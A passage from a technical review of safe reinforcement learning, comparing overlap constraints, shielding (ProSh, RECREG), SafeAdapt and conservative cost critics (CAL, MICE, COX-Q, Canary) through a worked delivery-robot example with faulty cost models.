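Here c_t is the observed cost, V_C is the cost critic's prediction for a state, and κ is a setting between 0 and 1. A larger κ gives more weight to observed costs and less to the critic. With the common values γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.95, the weights sum to about 17, so the estimate mostly reflects the next few dozen steps, and only the critic can account for later harm. The exclusion step is meant to compensate for this by joining local decisions into whole trajectories that avoid unsafe states.

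The abstract claims that both reward and safety improve monotonically, and that there are bounds on how much safety can worsen in one update. Monotonic improvement in both can't strictly hold in every problem. If the delivery robot never runs and takes the shortcut with probability 0.05, any change that raises its reward also raises its cost. The improvement is presumably subject to conditions or to the stated bounds. The abstract also reports significantly fewer violations than seven other methods on Safety-Gymnasium, with competitive task performance. It doesn't give the training objective, the measure of overlap, the bounds themselves, the names of the other methods or any figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

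### Measures of overlap

A simple measure of the overlap between a policy and an unsafe one is the total probability they share, Σ min(π(a), π_unsafe(a)) over all actions. *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* (2026) instead uses the geometry of the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is Σ √(π(a) π_unsafe(a)) in this report's notation. That paper uses overlap to keep each new policy close to the previous one, but the same quantity could measure closeness to an unsafe policy.

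Suppose the unsafe policy always takes the shortcut and the task policy takes it with probability 0.2. The shared probability is 0.2, but the Bhattacharyya coefficient is √0.2, or about 0.45. A limit of 0.2 would therefore allow the task policy to take the shortcut on up to 20% of trips if applied to the shared probability, but only 4% if applied to the coefficient.

Maximising KL divergence from the unsafe policy can fail completely. If the unsafe policy never walks, the divergence Σ π log(π/π_unsafe) is infinite as soon as the task policy walks with any probability. A robot that walks on 1% of trips and takes the shortcut on the other 99% would count as infinitely different from the unsafe policy. With the two policies swapped, the divergence is also infinite if the unsafe policy sometimes runs and the task policy never does, however often the robot takes the shortcut. Neural-network policies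 usually give every action some probability, which keeps the divergence finite, but harmless differences can still increase it more than removing dangerous actions does.

### The robot with an overlap limit

The following rule illustrates exclusion but is not sTRPO's objective. The unsafe policy chooses the action with the highest modelled cost and splits probability evenly among tied actions. The robot maximises its reward, but the probability it shares with the unsafe policy, Σ min(π(a), π_unsafe(a)), cannot exceed 0.2.

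| Cost model | Unsafe policy (walk, run, shortcut) | Robot's shortcut probability | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0, 1, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Model A halves every cost. This doesn't change which actions are most dangerous, so the exclusion rule gives the correct policy. A multiplier or trust region that relies on Model A for both estimates ends at a true cost of 0.4. Exclusion therefore has an advantage when the model gets only the scale of the costs wrong.

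Under Model B, the unsafe policy always runs. The robot can avoid any overlap with it by always taking the shortcut, which has a true cost of 1.0. The cost constraint limited the true cost to 0.4 because Model B still assigns the shortcut half its true cost. The overlap rule ignores that estimate because it depends only on which action the model rates most dangerous. Model C has the same unsafe policy and the same result.

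Even a small error in Model B can cause this failure. If the model gives running a cost of 1 and the shortcut a cost of 0.99, the unsafe policy still always runs, and the robot's true cost still rises from 0.2 to 1.0. Critic noise could easily cause a difference of that size.

Measuring the true cost doesn't repair the rule, because the overlap under Models B and C is already zero and tightening the overlap limit would have no effect. A multiplier with measured feasibility corrects Model B because it can keep increasing the penalty on a cost that the model underestimates. The safety part of sTRPO's joint advantage might provide a similar correction, since Model B still gives the shortcut a positive cost advantage. Whether the correction would be strong enough depends on how the method weighs that advantage against reward.

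Another possible remedy is to give every action some probability under the unsafe policy. Suppose the policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(modelled cost / 0.5), so that more costly actions are more likely. Under the same overlap limit, the robot's true cost is 0.14 with correct costs, 0.04 with Model A, 0.11 with Model B and 1.0 with Model C. The cost with Model B is no longer disastrous because the unsafe policy now takes the shortcut often enough for the limit to restrict the robot's use of it.

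But scale errors now matter. Halving every cost makes the unsafe policy closer to random, so it walks more often. Walking then uses up more of the permitted overlap, which makes the robot needlessly cautious. The number 0.5 also needs tuning. With 0.1 instead, the unsafe policy under Model B takes the shortcut less than 1% of the time, and the robot again always takes the shortcut.

### An overlap limit is not a cost limit

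The overlap limit of 0.2 enforced the right cost limit only because running and the shortcut both have a true cost of 1. If both had a true cost of 3, the rule would allow the same policy at a cost of 0.6, and meeting a cost limit of 0.2 would require an overlap limit of about 0.067. The rule doesn't depend on the scale of the costs, so scale errors don't affect it, but it also can't enforce a given cost limit without further calibration.

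This constraint can also fail when the cost model is perfect. Suppose five actions are equally dangerous, and the unsafe policy chooses each with probability 0.2. A task policy that always takes one of them shares only 0.2 of its probability with the unsafe policy, so it satisfies the constraint even though every action it takes is dangerous. The constraint restricts each dangerous action less as the number of such actions grows, because the unsafe policy spreads its probability over all of them.

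An unsafe policy that picks only the worst action has the opposite weakness. A robot might hit pedestrians, fall down stairs or damage its cargo. If hitting pedestrians has the highest cost, a policy trained to maximise cost may head straight for them and never approach the stairs, so its behaviour gives no warning about stairs. A designer could train a separate unsafe policy for each hazard and limit the overlap with each. This would handle Model B if running and the shortcut had their own unsafe policies, but it requires a list of hazards, which would not include the omitted hazard in Model C.

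If the rule applies separately at each step, the chance of taking one of the unsafe policy's preferred actions also grows with the length of the task. If the robot gives those actions 0.2 of its probability at each step, it has an 89% chance of taking at least one in ten steps. Those actions may be harmless in some states, but a single one may be fatal in others. Comparing occupancy measures instead of action probabilities would account for how often the agent reaches each state, but not for how much harm occurs there.

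Training the unsafe policy in simulation reduces the danger of learning it, but the simulator must correctly show which behaviour is most harmful. A simulator without pedestrians, for example, would not meet this requirement. Identifying the most harmful behaviour is easier than predicting the amount of harm, and it may be realistic when the hazards are well understood.

### Replacing risky actions

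Shielding checks an agent's actions at run time and replaces those that are too risky. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) distinguish shielding from methods that put safety into the learning objective, such as CMDP methods. RECREG trains a task policy for reward and a backup policy for safety. Before the agent acts, the shield estimates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy. If this probability is below the step's threshold, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

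The thresholds for all steps add up to at most ε, the permitted probability of an unsafe episode. The resulting guarantee requires a safe start and correct risk estimates. RECREG can obtain the estimates from known transition probabilities, a learned model or a learned safety critic. Only known transition probabilities guarantee safety from the beginning of training.

Long episodes require very accurate risk estimates. If ε is 0.05 and the shield divides it equally over 1,000 steps, each threshold is 0.00005, or one violation in 20,000 attempts. A critic that underestimates the risk by 0.0001 could permit actions with three times the threshold risk.

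A shield that checks actions one at a time is, like SGPC, stricter than a limit on expected cost, so it would never allow the delivery robot's shortcut.

### ProSh: a shield with a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, avoid this by shielding the probabilities of actions instead of the actions themselves. Their method, ProSh, gives the agent a running budget x for future cost, which starts at the cost limit or slightly below it. A backup critic Q_b(s,a) predicts the lowest future cost that any policy could achieve after taking action a. At each step, ProSh does the following:

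1. The task policy proposes probabilities for its actions and a budget for each action.
2. The shield raises any budget that is below Q_b(s,a), so that no action receives less than its predicted minimum cost.
3. If the average budget exceeds x, the shield mixes in the backup action, the one with the lowest predicted cost, until the average equals x.
4. The agent samples an action and carries the rest of its budget to the next step.

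If even the backup action is predicted to exceed the budget, the agent takes it anyway. Ignoring discounting, the backup action's share in the mixture is

(ȳ − x) / (ȳ − y_b),

where ȳ is the average budget from step 2 and y_b is the backup action's predicted cost.

Suppose the delivery robot proposes always taking the shortcut. With correct costs, ȳ is 1, x is 0.2 and y_b is 0, so the shield makes the robot walk on 80% of trips, which is the best policy within the limit. Under Models A and B, ȳ is 0.5, so the shield makes it walk on only 60% of trips, and the true cost is 0.4. Under Model C, the shortcut has a predicted cost of zero, so the shield never intervenes and the true cost is 1.0. A multiplier produces the same costs when the model supplies both estimates.

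In longer tasks, observed costs can help. For deterministic environments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a version that subtracts each observed cost from the budget, so an agent that incurs more cost than its critic predicted has less left for the rest of the episode. The robot does not benefit from this correction because it makes only one decision. Unrecorded costs would also not reduce the budget.

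ProSh's main theorem bounds expected discounted cost at approximately

d + 2Δ_b / (1 − γ_c),

where γ_c is the discount factor for cost and Δ_b is the backup critic's largest error in any state and action. An error of up to 2Δ_b can enter at each step, and adding these errors over time with discounting gives the factor 1/(1−γ_c). The bound holds for any task policy that goes through the shield, however much it changes between updates. In CPO, by contrast, a large update can cause a violation even when the cost advantages are exact.

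The critic must still be very accurate. The experiments use γ_c = 0.995, so the permitted excess is 400 times Δ_b. With a limit of 10, an error of 0.025 in a single state and action doubles the guaranteed maximum to 20. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can exceed a discounted cost of 200, so the guarantee rules out no policy once Δ_b reaches 0.5.

Exploration adds another term: if random behaviour replaces the shielded policy on 1% of steps, the corresponding bound rises by about 134. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest lowering the initial budget to compensate, but in this example that would make a budget of 10 negative. They also list conditions under which Δ_b falls towards zero, such as learning in small finite problems with enough exploration, but these conditions don't correct a faulty cost function.

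ProSh may not find the best policy. The proof that shielded policies can earn the best reward within the limit applies only to deterministic environments and assumes an accurate enough critic.

The practical version uses TD3 and alternates ordinary episodes with hybrid ones, in which the backup policy takes over at a random step. The hybrid episodes provide data on how well the backup policy can recover from situations the task policy creates. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared this version with five other algorithms on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using three random seeds. The cost limit was 10 on the running and circling tasks and 5 on the two navigation tasks.

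ProSh stayed within the limit throughout training on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and after a short initial period on the two circling tasks. On the two navigation tasks, its average cost was mostly within the limit, but the spread between seeds extended above it, and the paper counts ProSh as unsafe on PointGoal. CPO earned more reward than ProSh on both tasks but exceeded the limit. PPO-Saute, a method that adds the remaining budget to the state, was safe on all six tasks but earned very little reward on the navigation tasks.

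ProSh does much better in practice than its worst-case bound suggests. The comparison with other algorithms may favor ProSh somewhat, because it used different learning rates for different tasks while the others mostly used a software library's default settings. The experiments also used only three seeds, which is few for judging safety during training.

### SafeAdapt: a certified region of parameters

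An agent that is safe on one task may forget its safe behaviour when it learns another. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, prevent this by restricting the policy's parameters. Before training on the new task, their method finds a region around the current parameters in which every policy behaves safely on the original task. They call this region a Rashomon set.

The method starts from a labelling function that marks an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state on the next step. The method then lists every state with at least one unsafe action, along with the safe actions in that state. Finally, it looks for the largest box in parameter space in which the policy gives enough probability to safe actions in all of these states.

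In each listed state, the combined probability of the safe actions must exceed M/(1+M), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. If M is 2, for example, the combined probability must exceed 2/3. At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/3, while the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3, so the most probable action is safe. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may reject some safe policies.

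Anisimov and colleagues check the whole box of parameters at once using interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. The ranges become looser in deeper networks, which can make the certified box smaller. During training on the new task, the algorithm clips the parameters back into the box after each update. Unlike a shield, the algorithm doesn't need to intervene when the agent runs.

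The guarantee requires finite sets of states and actions, at least one safe action in every listed state, an original policy that already passes the test, and an agent that always takes its most probable action. The labels must also be correct. The guarantee covers only the original task, so it doesn't protect the agent from new hazards in the task it is learning.

The experiments used two small grid worlds and ten seeds. In Frozen Lake, the agent must avoid holes, which move between tasks. In Poisoned Apple, it must collect safe apples and avoid poisoned ones. The comparison methods were ordinary retraining and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the original task. The next table gives results after retraining.

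| Task | Method | Critical states with a safe action chosen, original task | Safe episodes, original task | Reward on new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, standard 4×4 | Ordinary | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, diagonal 8×8 | Ordinary | 49% | 0% | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 79% | 12% | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.88 |
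| Poisoned Apple, 5×5 | Ordinary | 93% | 100% | 0.96 |
| | EWC | 93% | 100% | 0.86 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |

SafeAdapt preserved safety in every case, as the theorem guarantees. The restriction did not reduce success on the smaller grids, but it did on the 8×8 grid. After ordinary retraining on the 4×4 grid, the policy still chose safe actions in 88% of the critical states, but an unsafe action in one state on its usual route was enough to make most episodes unsafe.

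Suppose the labelling function marks any delivery robot action with a modelled cost above zero as unsafe. The robot must then always walk under correct costs and under Models A and B, so its true cost is zero in all three cases. The ranking error that makes the overlap rule fail does not make SafeAdapt fail, because the labels mark every recognised danger, not just the worst one. However, the robot can't use its permitted cost of 0.2 and earns nothing. Under Model C, the labels mark the shortcut as safe, so SafeAdapt could certify a policy that always takes it, at a true cost of 1.0.

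The labels also cover only one step ahead. In the emergency-braking example, the mistake that leaves a car unable to stop may happen several steps before the collision, at a point where the labels mark no action as unsafe. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving the labels from a shield that accounts for several steps. Extending the method to continuous states is harder, because the proof relies on checking every safety-critical state.

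## Why learned critics underestimate cost, and how estimates are made conservative

A cost critic's errors usually don't cancel out, even when they are too high as often as they are too low, because the policy chooses actions partly by the critic's predictions and so favours those whose cost the critic underestimates. Several methods compensate by deliberately raising the cost estimate. They differ mainly in how they decide how much to add and where.

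### How choosing low estimates creates a bias

Suppose a state offers ten actions, each with a true future cost of 1. The critic's prediction for each action has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. A prediction picked at random is correct on average. But the lowest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so if the policy picks the action with the lowest predicted cost, that prediction averages about 0.85, which is about 0.15 too low. The bias is proportional to the error's standard deviation and grows slowly with the number of actions, from 0.06 with two actions to 0.25 with a hundred.

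Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form of this result, which they take from a 1993 paper by Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz:

E[ min Q̂_C(s,a) ] ≤ min Q_C(s,a).

Here Q̂_C is the true cost value Q_C plus noise with mean zero, and both minima are over the available actions. A constrained policy is also trained to increase reward, but whenever the Lagrange multiplier is above zero, it favours the action with the lowest estimated cost among those with equal reward. With continuous actions, following the critic's gradient has much the same effect, because it moves the policy towards dips in the predicted cost whether or not they are real.

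The bias is smaller when the actions' true costs differ by much more than the noise in the estimates, because the noise then rarely changes which action has the lowest estimated cost. Costs measured in fresh runs of the policy don't have this bias, because their errors didn't affect which actions were chosen.

### Bootstrapping and old data

A temporal-difference critic trains on its own predictions (bootstrapping), so the bias feeds back into itself. Suppose the predictions for the next state are already b too low on average. Choosing the lowest of them adds another 0.15, and training passes γ times the total back to the current prediction. The bias stops growing when

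b = γ(b + 0.15), which gives b = 0.15γ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the bias b is about 15. A limit of 25 over 1,000 steps corresponds to a discounted total of about 2.5, so a bias this large would make the estimate useless. The calculation shows how a small error at each step can become a large one, but the bias of real critics should be much smaller, because the calculation assumes ten equally costly actions in every state, a policy that always picks the lowest prediction, and noise that never averages out.

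Experience can correct an underestimate. An on-policy agent that shifts towards an action whose cost it underestimates soon takes that action, records the actual cost and raises its prediction. An off-policy critic learns from a replay buffer in which that action may be rare, so the error can last much longer. Wu and colleagues add that the mismatch between the data and the current policy also increases the noise.

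One study measured the bias in SAC-Lag, the multiplier version of SAC, by comparing its critic's cost predictions on two tasks with the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes. The critic severely underestimated cost, and the policy often exceeded the cost limit. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* reports a similar comparison for CPO and the PID multiplier method, using 1,000 episodes per estimate. Both methods consistently underestimated cost, although both are on-policy.

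The selection argument seems to explain the on-policy results less completely, because those critics soon receive data from the new policy. Delay may also contribute, since a critic that lags behind a policy whose cost is rising will underestimate that cost. Whatever the cause, a constant shift in the predictions, such as SGPC's recentring, cannot correct errors that differ between actions.

### Raising predictions for unfamiliar actions

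Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, developed an early correction. Their cost is 1 for a catastrophic failure, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise, so the critic predicts the probability of failure. They add a term to its usual training loss:

α ( E_data[Q_C] − E_π[Q_C] ).

The first average uses recorded actions and the second uses actions drawn from the current policy in the same states. Minimising this term raises predictions for actions that the policy takes more often than the data do, and lowers them for the rest. For a one-step problem like the delivery robot's, the prediction works out as

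Q_C(a) = c(a) + α ( π(a)/p(a) − 1 ),

where c(a) is the recorded cost and p(a) is the action's share of the data. If the shortcut makes up 10% of the recorded trips and the policy now takes it on 20%, its predicted cost rises by α. The increase disappears once the data catch up with the policy. The term therefore slows a move towards unfamiliar actions, which gives the critic time to learn their cost, but does not permanently discourage them.

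The agent also uses the critic while it acts. It redraws its action up to 100 times until the predicted failure probability is below a threshold, and if no draw passes, it takes the one with the lowest prediction. Policy updates use a multiplier within a KL trust region. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy's failure probability is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1−γ) + √(2δ) γ ε / (1−γ)²,

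where χ is the permitted failure probability, ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates cost advantages. The last term is CPO's worst-case excess, so a large enough Δ would cancel it. But with δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the paper's condition requires Δ to exceed 28. Predictions are capped at 1, so an advantage cannot be overestimated by more than 2, and the condition is impossible to meet at these settings.

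In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, with χ = 0.03 and four seeds, the method had up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures during training than earlier methods, at similar reward. CPO and an ensemble-based critic also reached almost zero failures, but later. Even with χ = 0, there were quite a few early failures because the critic was still inaccurate. Average failures fell below the threshold after about 500 episodes.

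Raising predictions can also distort the direction estimate. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, argue that conservative critics often inflate or flatten predicted costs so much that the policy gets little guidance on how to reduce them. Their Uncertain Safety Critic adjusts the strength of the conservative term for each sample, using the score

u(s,a) = gᵀ ( Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + ηI )⁻¹ g.

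Here g is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the critic's parameters, gᵢ is the same gradient for sample i in the batch, I is the identity matrix and η is a small constant. The score is low if the batch contains many samples that affect the critic in the same way, and high if the sample is unusual. The term's weight is log(1 + u), doubled when the predicted cost is above the batch average.

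A second step moves the predictions for the most uncertain samples towards those of nearby samples with low uncertainty. This works if cost changes smoothly, but it could make the critic miss a small hazard between two familiar safe areas.

The printed loss raises the predicted cost of recorded actions relative to randomly chosen ones, while Bharadhwaj and colleagues' term does the opposite. It is therefore unclear how the printed loss would correct underestimates for actions missing from the data. The next table gives mean reward and then mean cost for three versions of the safety critic.

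| Task and cost limit | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1, 1 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2, 5 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1, 5 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2, 5 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach, 5 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
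| HalfCheetah, 0.1 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The new critic had a lower mean cost than the conservative one on five tasks and a higher reward on four, but it met the cost limit on only two. On the car tasks, the differences in cost are small compared with the reported spread. The abstract's figure of about 40% fewer violations roughly matches the results on the button tasks relative to DDPG, an agent trained without a safety constraint.

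A map of predicted costs on CarGoal2 supports the argument more strongly. The mean squared error in the map's gradients was 0.10 for the new critic, 0.58 for the plain one and 1.95 for the conservative one. Yet the conservative critic was the best at separating safe areas from unsafe ones, with a contrast error of 0.04 compared with 0.08 for the new critic. A critic can therefore get better at identifying unsafe areas while its gradients become less useful for avoiding them.

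### Disagreement between critics

Wu and colleagues estimate uncertainty by training several critics on the same data from different initial weights. Their method, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), replaces the usual cost estimate with an upper confidence bound:

Q̂_UCB = (mean of the critics' predictions) + k × (standard deviation of the predictions).

CAL uses this bound to update both the policy and the multiplier. In the policy update, it also replaces the multiplier λ with

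max( 0, λ + κ( E[Q̂_UCB] − d ) ),

where κ sets the strength of the adjustment. The added term works like the proportional term in PID control. Wu and colleagues prove that if κ is large enough, a measure of how fast the policy and multiplier are changing decreases steadily near a local optimum. They call this local policy convexification. It also helps the critics, because a policy that swings less collects more data near its final behaviour. The critics then agree more closely there and the safety margin shrinks.

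In tests with six seeds, CAL matched the reward and constraint satisfaction of leading on-policy methods while using far less data. Both parts seem necessary. Setting k = 0 increased violations significantly, and the final policies exceeded the limit on PointButton2 and CarButton1. Setting κ = 0 made reward and cost oscillate severely.

Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on an advertising platform, where the policy sets bids to maximise advertisers' total payments while meeting their targets for return on investment. The test covered 204.8 million bids over four weeks, and the policy could change only once a week. CAL produced the highest payments every week but the lowest violation rate in only two of the four, so most of its advantage was in payments. Its violation rate was 30.6% in the first week and 17.3% in the last.

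Whether the upper bound exceeds the true cost depends on why the critics are wrong. Each critic's error has a part that all the critics share and a part of its own. The individual parts partly cancel in the mean, and their size determines the standard deviation. The shared part stays in the mean and doesn't affect the standard deviation.

Suppose five critics predict costs of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for the delivery robot's shortcut, whose true cost is 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.14, so with k = 2 the bound is 0.78. A robot that relied on this bound would take the shortcut on about 26% of trips instead of 20%. A k of about 3.5 would correct the error, but that value can't be determined from the predictions. If all five critics learn Model A, they all predict 0.5, so the standard deviation is zero and no k raises the bound. Under Model C they all predict zero,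 and further trips only reduce their uncertainty.

Experiments provide evidence that critics share errors. On PointButton2, where costs are rare, CAL's upper bound did not overestimate cost early in training. *Controlling Underestimation Bias* reports that using the higher of two critics' predictions, a method adapted from TD3, reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. The paper attributes the remaining underestimation to correlation between the two networks.

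### Extra cost near remembered dangers

The main method in that paper, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), keeps a memory of states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. It then adds an artificial cost to states that resemble them:

c_I = √( Σ ξ / (ℓᵢ² + ξ) ).

The sum runs over the ten nearest remembered states, ℓᵢ is the distance to each of them, and ξ is 0.001. A remembered state at distance zero contributes 1 to the sum, while one at distance 0.1 contributes only 0.09, so the extra cost is very local. The critic trains on c + βc_I, and after each update the method changes the weight β to

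max( 0, γⁿ( β − αe/c_I ) ),

where n is the number of updates, α is a step size and e is the critic's prediction minus the discounted cost observed in recent runs. If the critic reads too low, e is negative and the correction raises β.

The factor γⁿ shrinks the artificial cost toward zero, so in small finite problems the critic provably converges to the true cost values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. With γ = 0.99, the factor falls below 0.01 after about 460 updates. The method therefore gives little protection if the critic starts to underestimate cost late in training.

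MICE can use either CPO's update or a PID multiplier. For the CPO version, the worst-case bound is CPO's bound minus I, the expected total of the added cost. CPO's permitted excess was about 140 in the earlier example, so this total would have to be extremely large for the guarantee to be useful. The bound also assumes exact cost advantages, so it shows the effect of a stricter limit but gives little information about the critic's bias.

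The experiments used eight navigation and running tasks, six seeds, 10 million steps and a cost limit of 25. MICE stayed within the limit throughout training on the running tasks, and it generally had fewer violations than the standard methods at similar reward. Its critic's average error approached zero.

An ablation suggests that where cost is added matters. Replacing the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered reward, and a constant of 5 caused more violations than a constant of 3. The larger constant should have been safer if adding more cost everywhere were enough.

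MICE treats recorded costs as correct, both when it stores states and when it adjusts β. β rises if the critic halves correctly recorded costs, but if the records themselves follow Model A, β falls as soon as the critic matches the halved costs. Under Model C, the shortcut never enters the memory. The paper acknowledges that real cost signals may be noisy and suggests storing states by their expected future cost instead, but that estimate would also leave out an unrecorded harm.

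### Predicting the distribution of costs

The other two methods use more information about how cost varies between runs. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* introduces COX-Q, whose five critics each predict quantiles of the distribution of future cost. The method pools and sorts these quantiles, then drops the lowest tenth, which raises the average. The size of the increase depends on how much the predicted costs vary. If the dropped values are all zero, the average rises by 11%. If all the predicted costs are the same, the average doesn't change, even if the prediction is far too low.

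COX-Q also addresses a problem that conservative critics can create. An agent that avoids uncertain actions may never collect the data that would show them to be safe. COX-Q therefore learns from conservative estimates but explores with optimistic ones. It shifts the policy's action towards a higher optimistic reward estimate, and where predicted cost is above the limit, it chooses a direction that should not raise cost or lower reward. If predicted cost would rise by s per unit of movement, the length of the shift is

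min( η, (d − Q̂_C)/s ),

where η is the largest shift that a KL limit allows. If predicted cost is already over the limit and would rise further, the agent doesn't shift its action at all. The KL limit also tightens when recent costs are too high.

This control assumes accurate cost predictions, which the paper acknowledges are unlikely early in training. On running tasks, where the agent receives frequent cost signals, COX-Q kept the cost of data collection close to the limit or below it. On navigation tasks, dropping quantiles slowed learning, so the method used an upper estimate based on the costliest outcomes. COX-Q still underestimated cost early in training there and exceeded the limit in both data collection and testing. The paper concludes that when costs are rare, underestimation is a bigger obstacle than exploration.

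A driving test compared COX-Q with CAL and with ORAC, a method that explores optimistically without limiting the cost of exploration. Each entry in the next table gives collisions in 2,000 test episodes, then unsafe events during training.

| Scenario | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 186 / 1,544 | 97 / 3,215 | 99 / 1,665 |
| Intersection | 23 / 739 | 18 / 3,589 | 12 / 1,123 |
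| T-junction | 36 / 1,675 | 28 / 3,837 | 21 / 1,794 |

COX-Q had about half as many test collisions as CAL in the first two scenarios, but more unsafe events during training in all three. It had 7% to 8% more in overtaking and at the T-junction, and about 50% more at the intersection. ORAC's low collision count in overtaking is misleading, because the car ran out of time in 887 episodes. Each method had only one training run, so small differences mean little.

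None of the methods came close to meeting the cost limit of 0.01. An unsafe event has a cost of 10, so the limit allows about one event per 1,000 episodes. COX-Q had about one per 20 in the overtaking scenario. Other cars in that scenario change lanes instantly and without signalling, which makes some collisions very hard to avoid.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* deals with variation between episodes that would remain even if the critic were perfect. Its algorithm, Canary, limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds d to at most ε. Cantelli's inequality bounds this probability using only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the episode cost, and the resulting constraint is

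μ + σ √(1/ε − 1) ≤ d.

With ε = 0.02, the square root is 7, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. Canary enforces this with CPO-style updates. It also adds the cost incurred so far to the state so that critics can estimate the variance.

The inequality holds for any distribution with a finite mean and variance, and no bound based on those two numbers alone can be tighter. Assuming a normal distribution would allow a much smaller margin but can badly understate the risk. On EcoAnt, a task where a four-legged robot has a limited battery, a normal approximation understated the violation probability by a factor of about 2 million.

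Another advantage is that every episode with a cost helps to estimate the mean and variance. A direct estimate of the violation probability depends on the few episodes that exceed the limit, about 2 in 100 at this threshold. Canary loses this advantage when most episodes have no cost.

With a 2% target for violation probability (ε = 0.02) and 30 seeds, Canary had the lowest violation probability on all three tasks. On EcoAnt, it averaged 0.2%, and every seed met the target. A version of CPO that directly limited the violation probability averaged 3.0%, and none of its seeds met the target. On the other two tasks, 87% of Canary's seeds met the target.

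Much of this safety comes from slack in the inequality. On two tasks, including EcoAnt, every seed ended up violating the Cantelli constraint, although most still met the 2% target.

If at most 2% of trips may cost more than 0.2, the delivery robot could take the shortcut on 2% of trips, but the Cantelli constraint allows only about 0.08%. This slack leaves room for some errors, since Model A would raise the share to only 0.3%. Under Model C, however, the mean and standard deviation both appear to be zero, so the robot always takes the shortcut.

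### What each uncertainty estimate must capture

The corrections respond to different signals, so they fail under different conditions.

| Method | Source of caution | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative safety critic | Difference between the policy's actions and the data | The dangerous underestimates are for actions that are rare in the data |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | Unfamiliarity of a sample to the critic | Errors are larger for unfamiliar samples, and nearby actions have similar costs |
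| CAL | Disagreement between critics | k times the disagreement is at least as large as the error in the critics' mean |
| MICE | Similarity to states with recorded costs | New dangers resemble remembered ones |
| COX-Q | Spread of outcomes and disagreement between critics | Critics disagree where they lack data, and cost predictions are accurate enough to limit exploration |
| Canary | Variation in cost between episodes | The estimated mean and variance are accurate |

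Pooling the quantiles gives all of COX-Q's critics similar training signals, which makes its condition harder to meet. The paper lists this as its main limitation, because the critics may then give similar estimates even for situations that were rare in the training data.

All six methods also assume that the recorded costs are right. Unfamiliarity and disagreement may delay the robot's first few trips on Model C's shortcut, but both decrease as the robot records more trips without a cost.

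### The price of caution

A conservative estimate excludes some policies that are safe. If the robot's estimate of its expected cost is 0.1 too high, it takes the shortcut with probability 0.1 instead of 0.2, and its expected reward falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If the estimate is more than 0.2 too high, even always walking appears to break the limit, so no policy looks feasible. A multiplier would then rise without bound, and CPO would never leave its recovery phase, so the robot would be safe but get no reward.

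The same can happen with the Cantelli constraint even when every estimate is exact. If the episode cost has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 under every policy, the constraint with ε = 0.02 requires a limit of at least 45. No policy would satisfy it with a limit of 40, even if the cost of every episode were at most 30.

In the experiments, conservatism reduced reward less severely. Canary earned a reward of 81 on EcoAnt, compared with 203 for CPO, although CPO missed the safety target. On PointGoal, a trust-region method that limits the average cost of the worst episodes was as reliable as Canary and earned 6.4, compared with Canary's 4.0. Bharadhwaj and colleagues found that stricter failure limits slowed the growth of reward, and Wu and colleagues found that setting k too high reduced reward.

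The right amount of caution also depends on the task. Wu and colleagues updated CAL's networks 20 times per environment step, with cost signals based on the robot's actual speed. The COX-Q experiments used costs of 0 or 1, and the same update rate quickly made CAL too cautious, so they used one update per step. A designer who tunes the margin on a task with frequent costs may therefore need to tune it again for a task with rare costs, where there is less data for tuning.

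## Constraints that hold under the worst plausible environment model

A conservative critic adds caution to its own predictions. A robust constrained Markov decision process (robust CMDP) builds the caution into the problem instead. The designer specifies an uncertainty set U, a collection of environment models that might be the true one, and the policy must meet the cost limit under all of them. The problem is to

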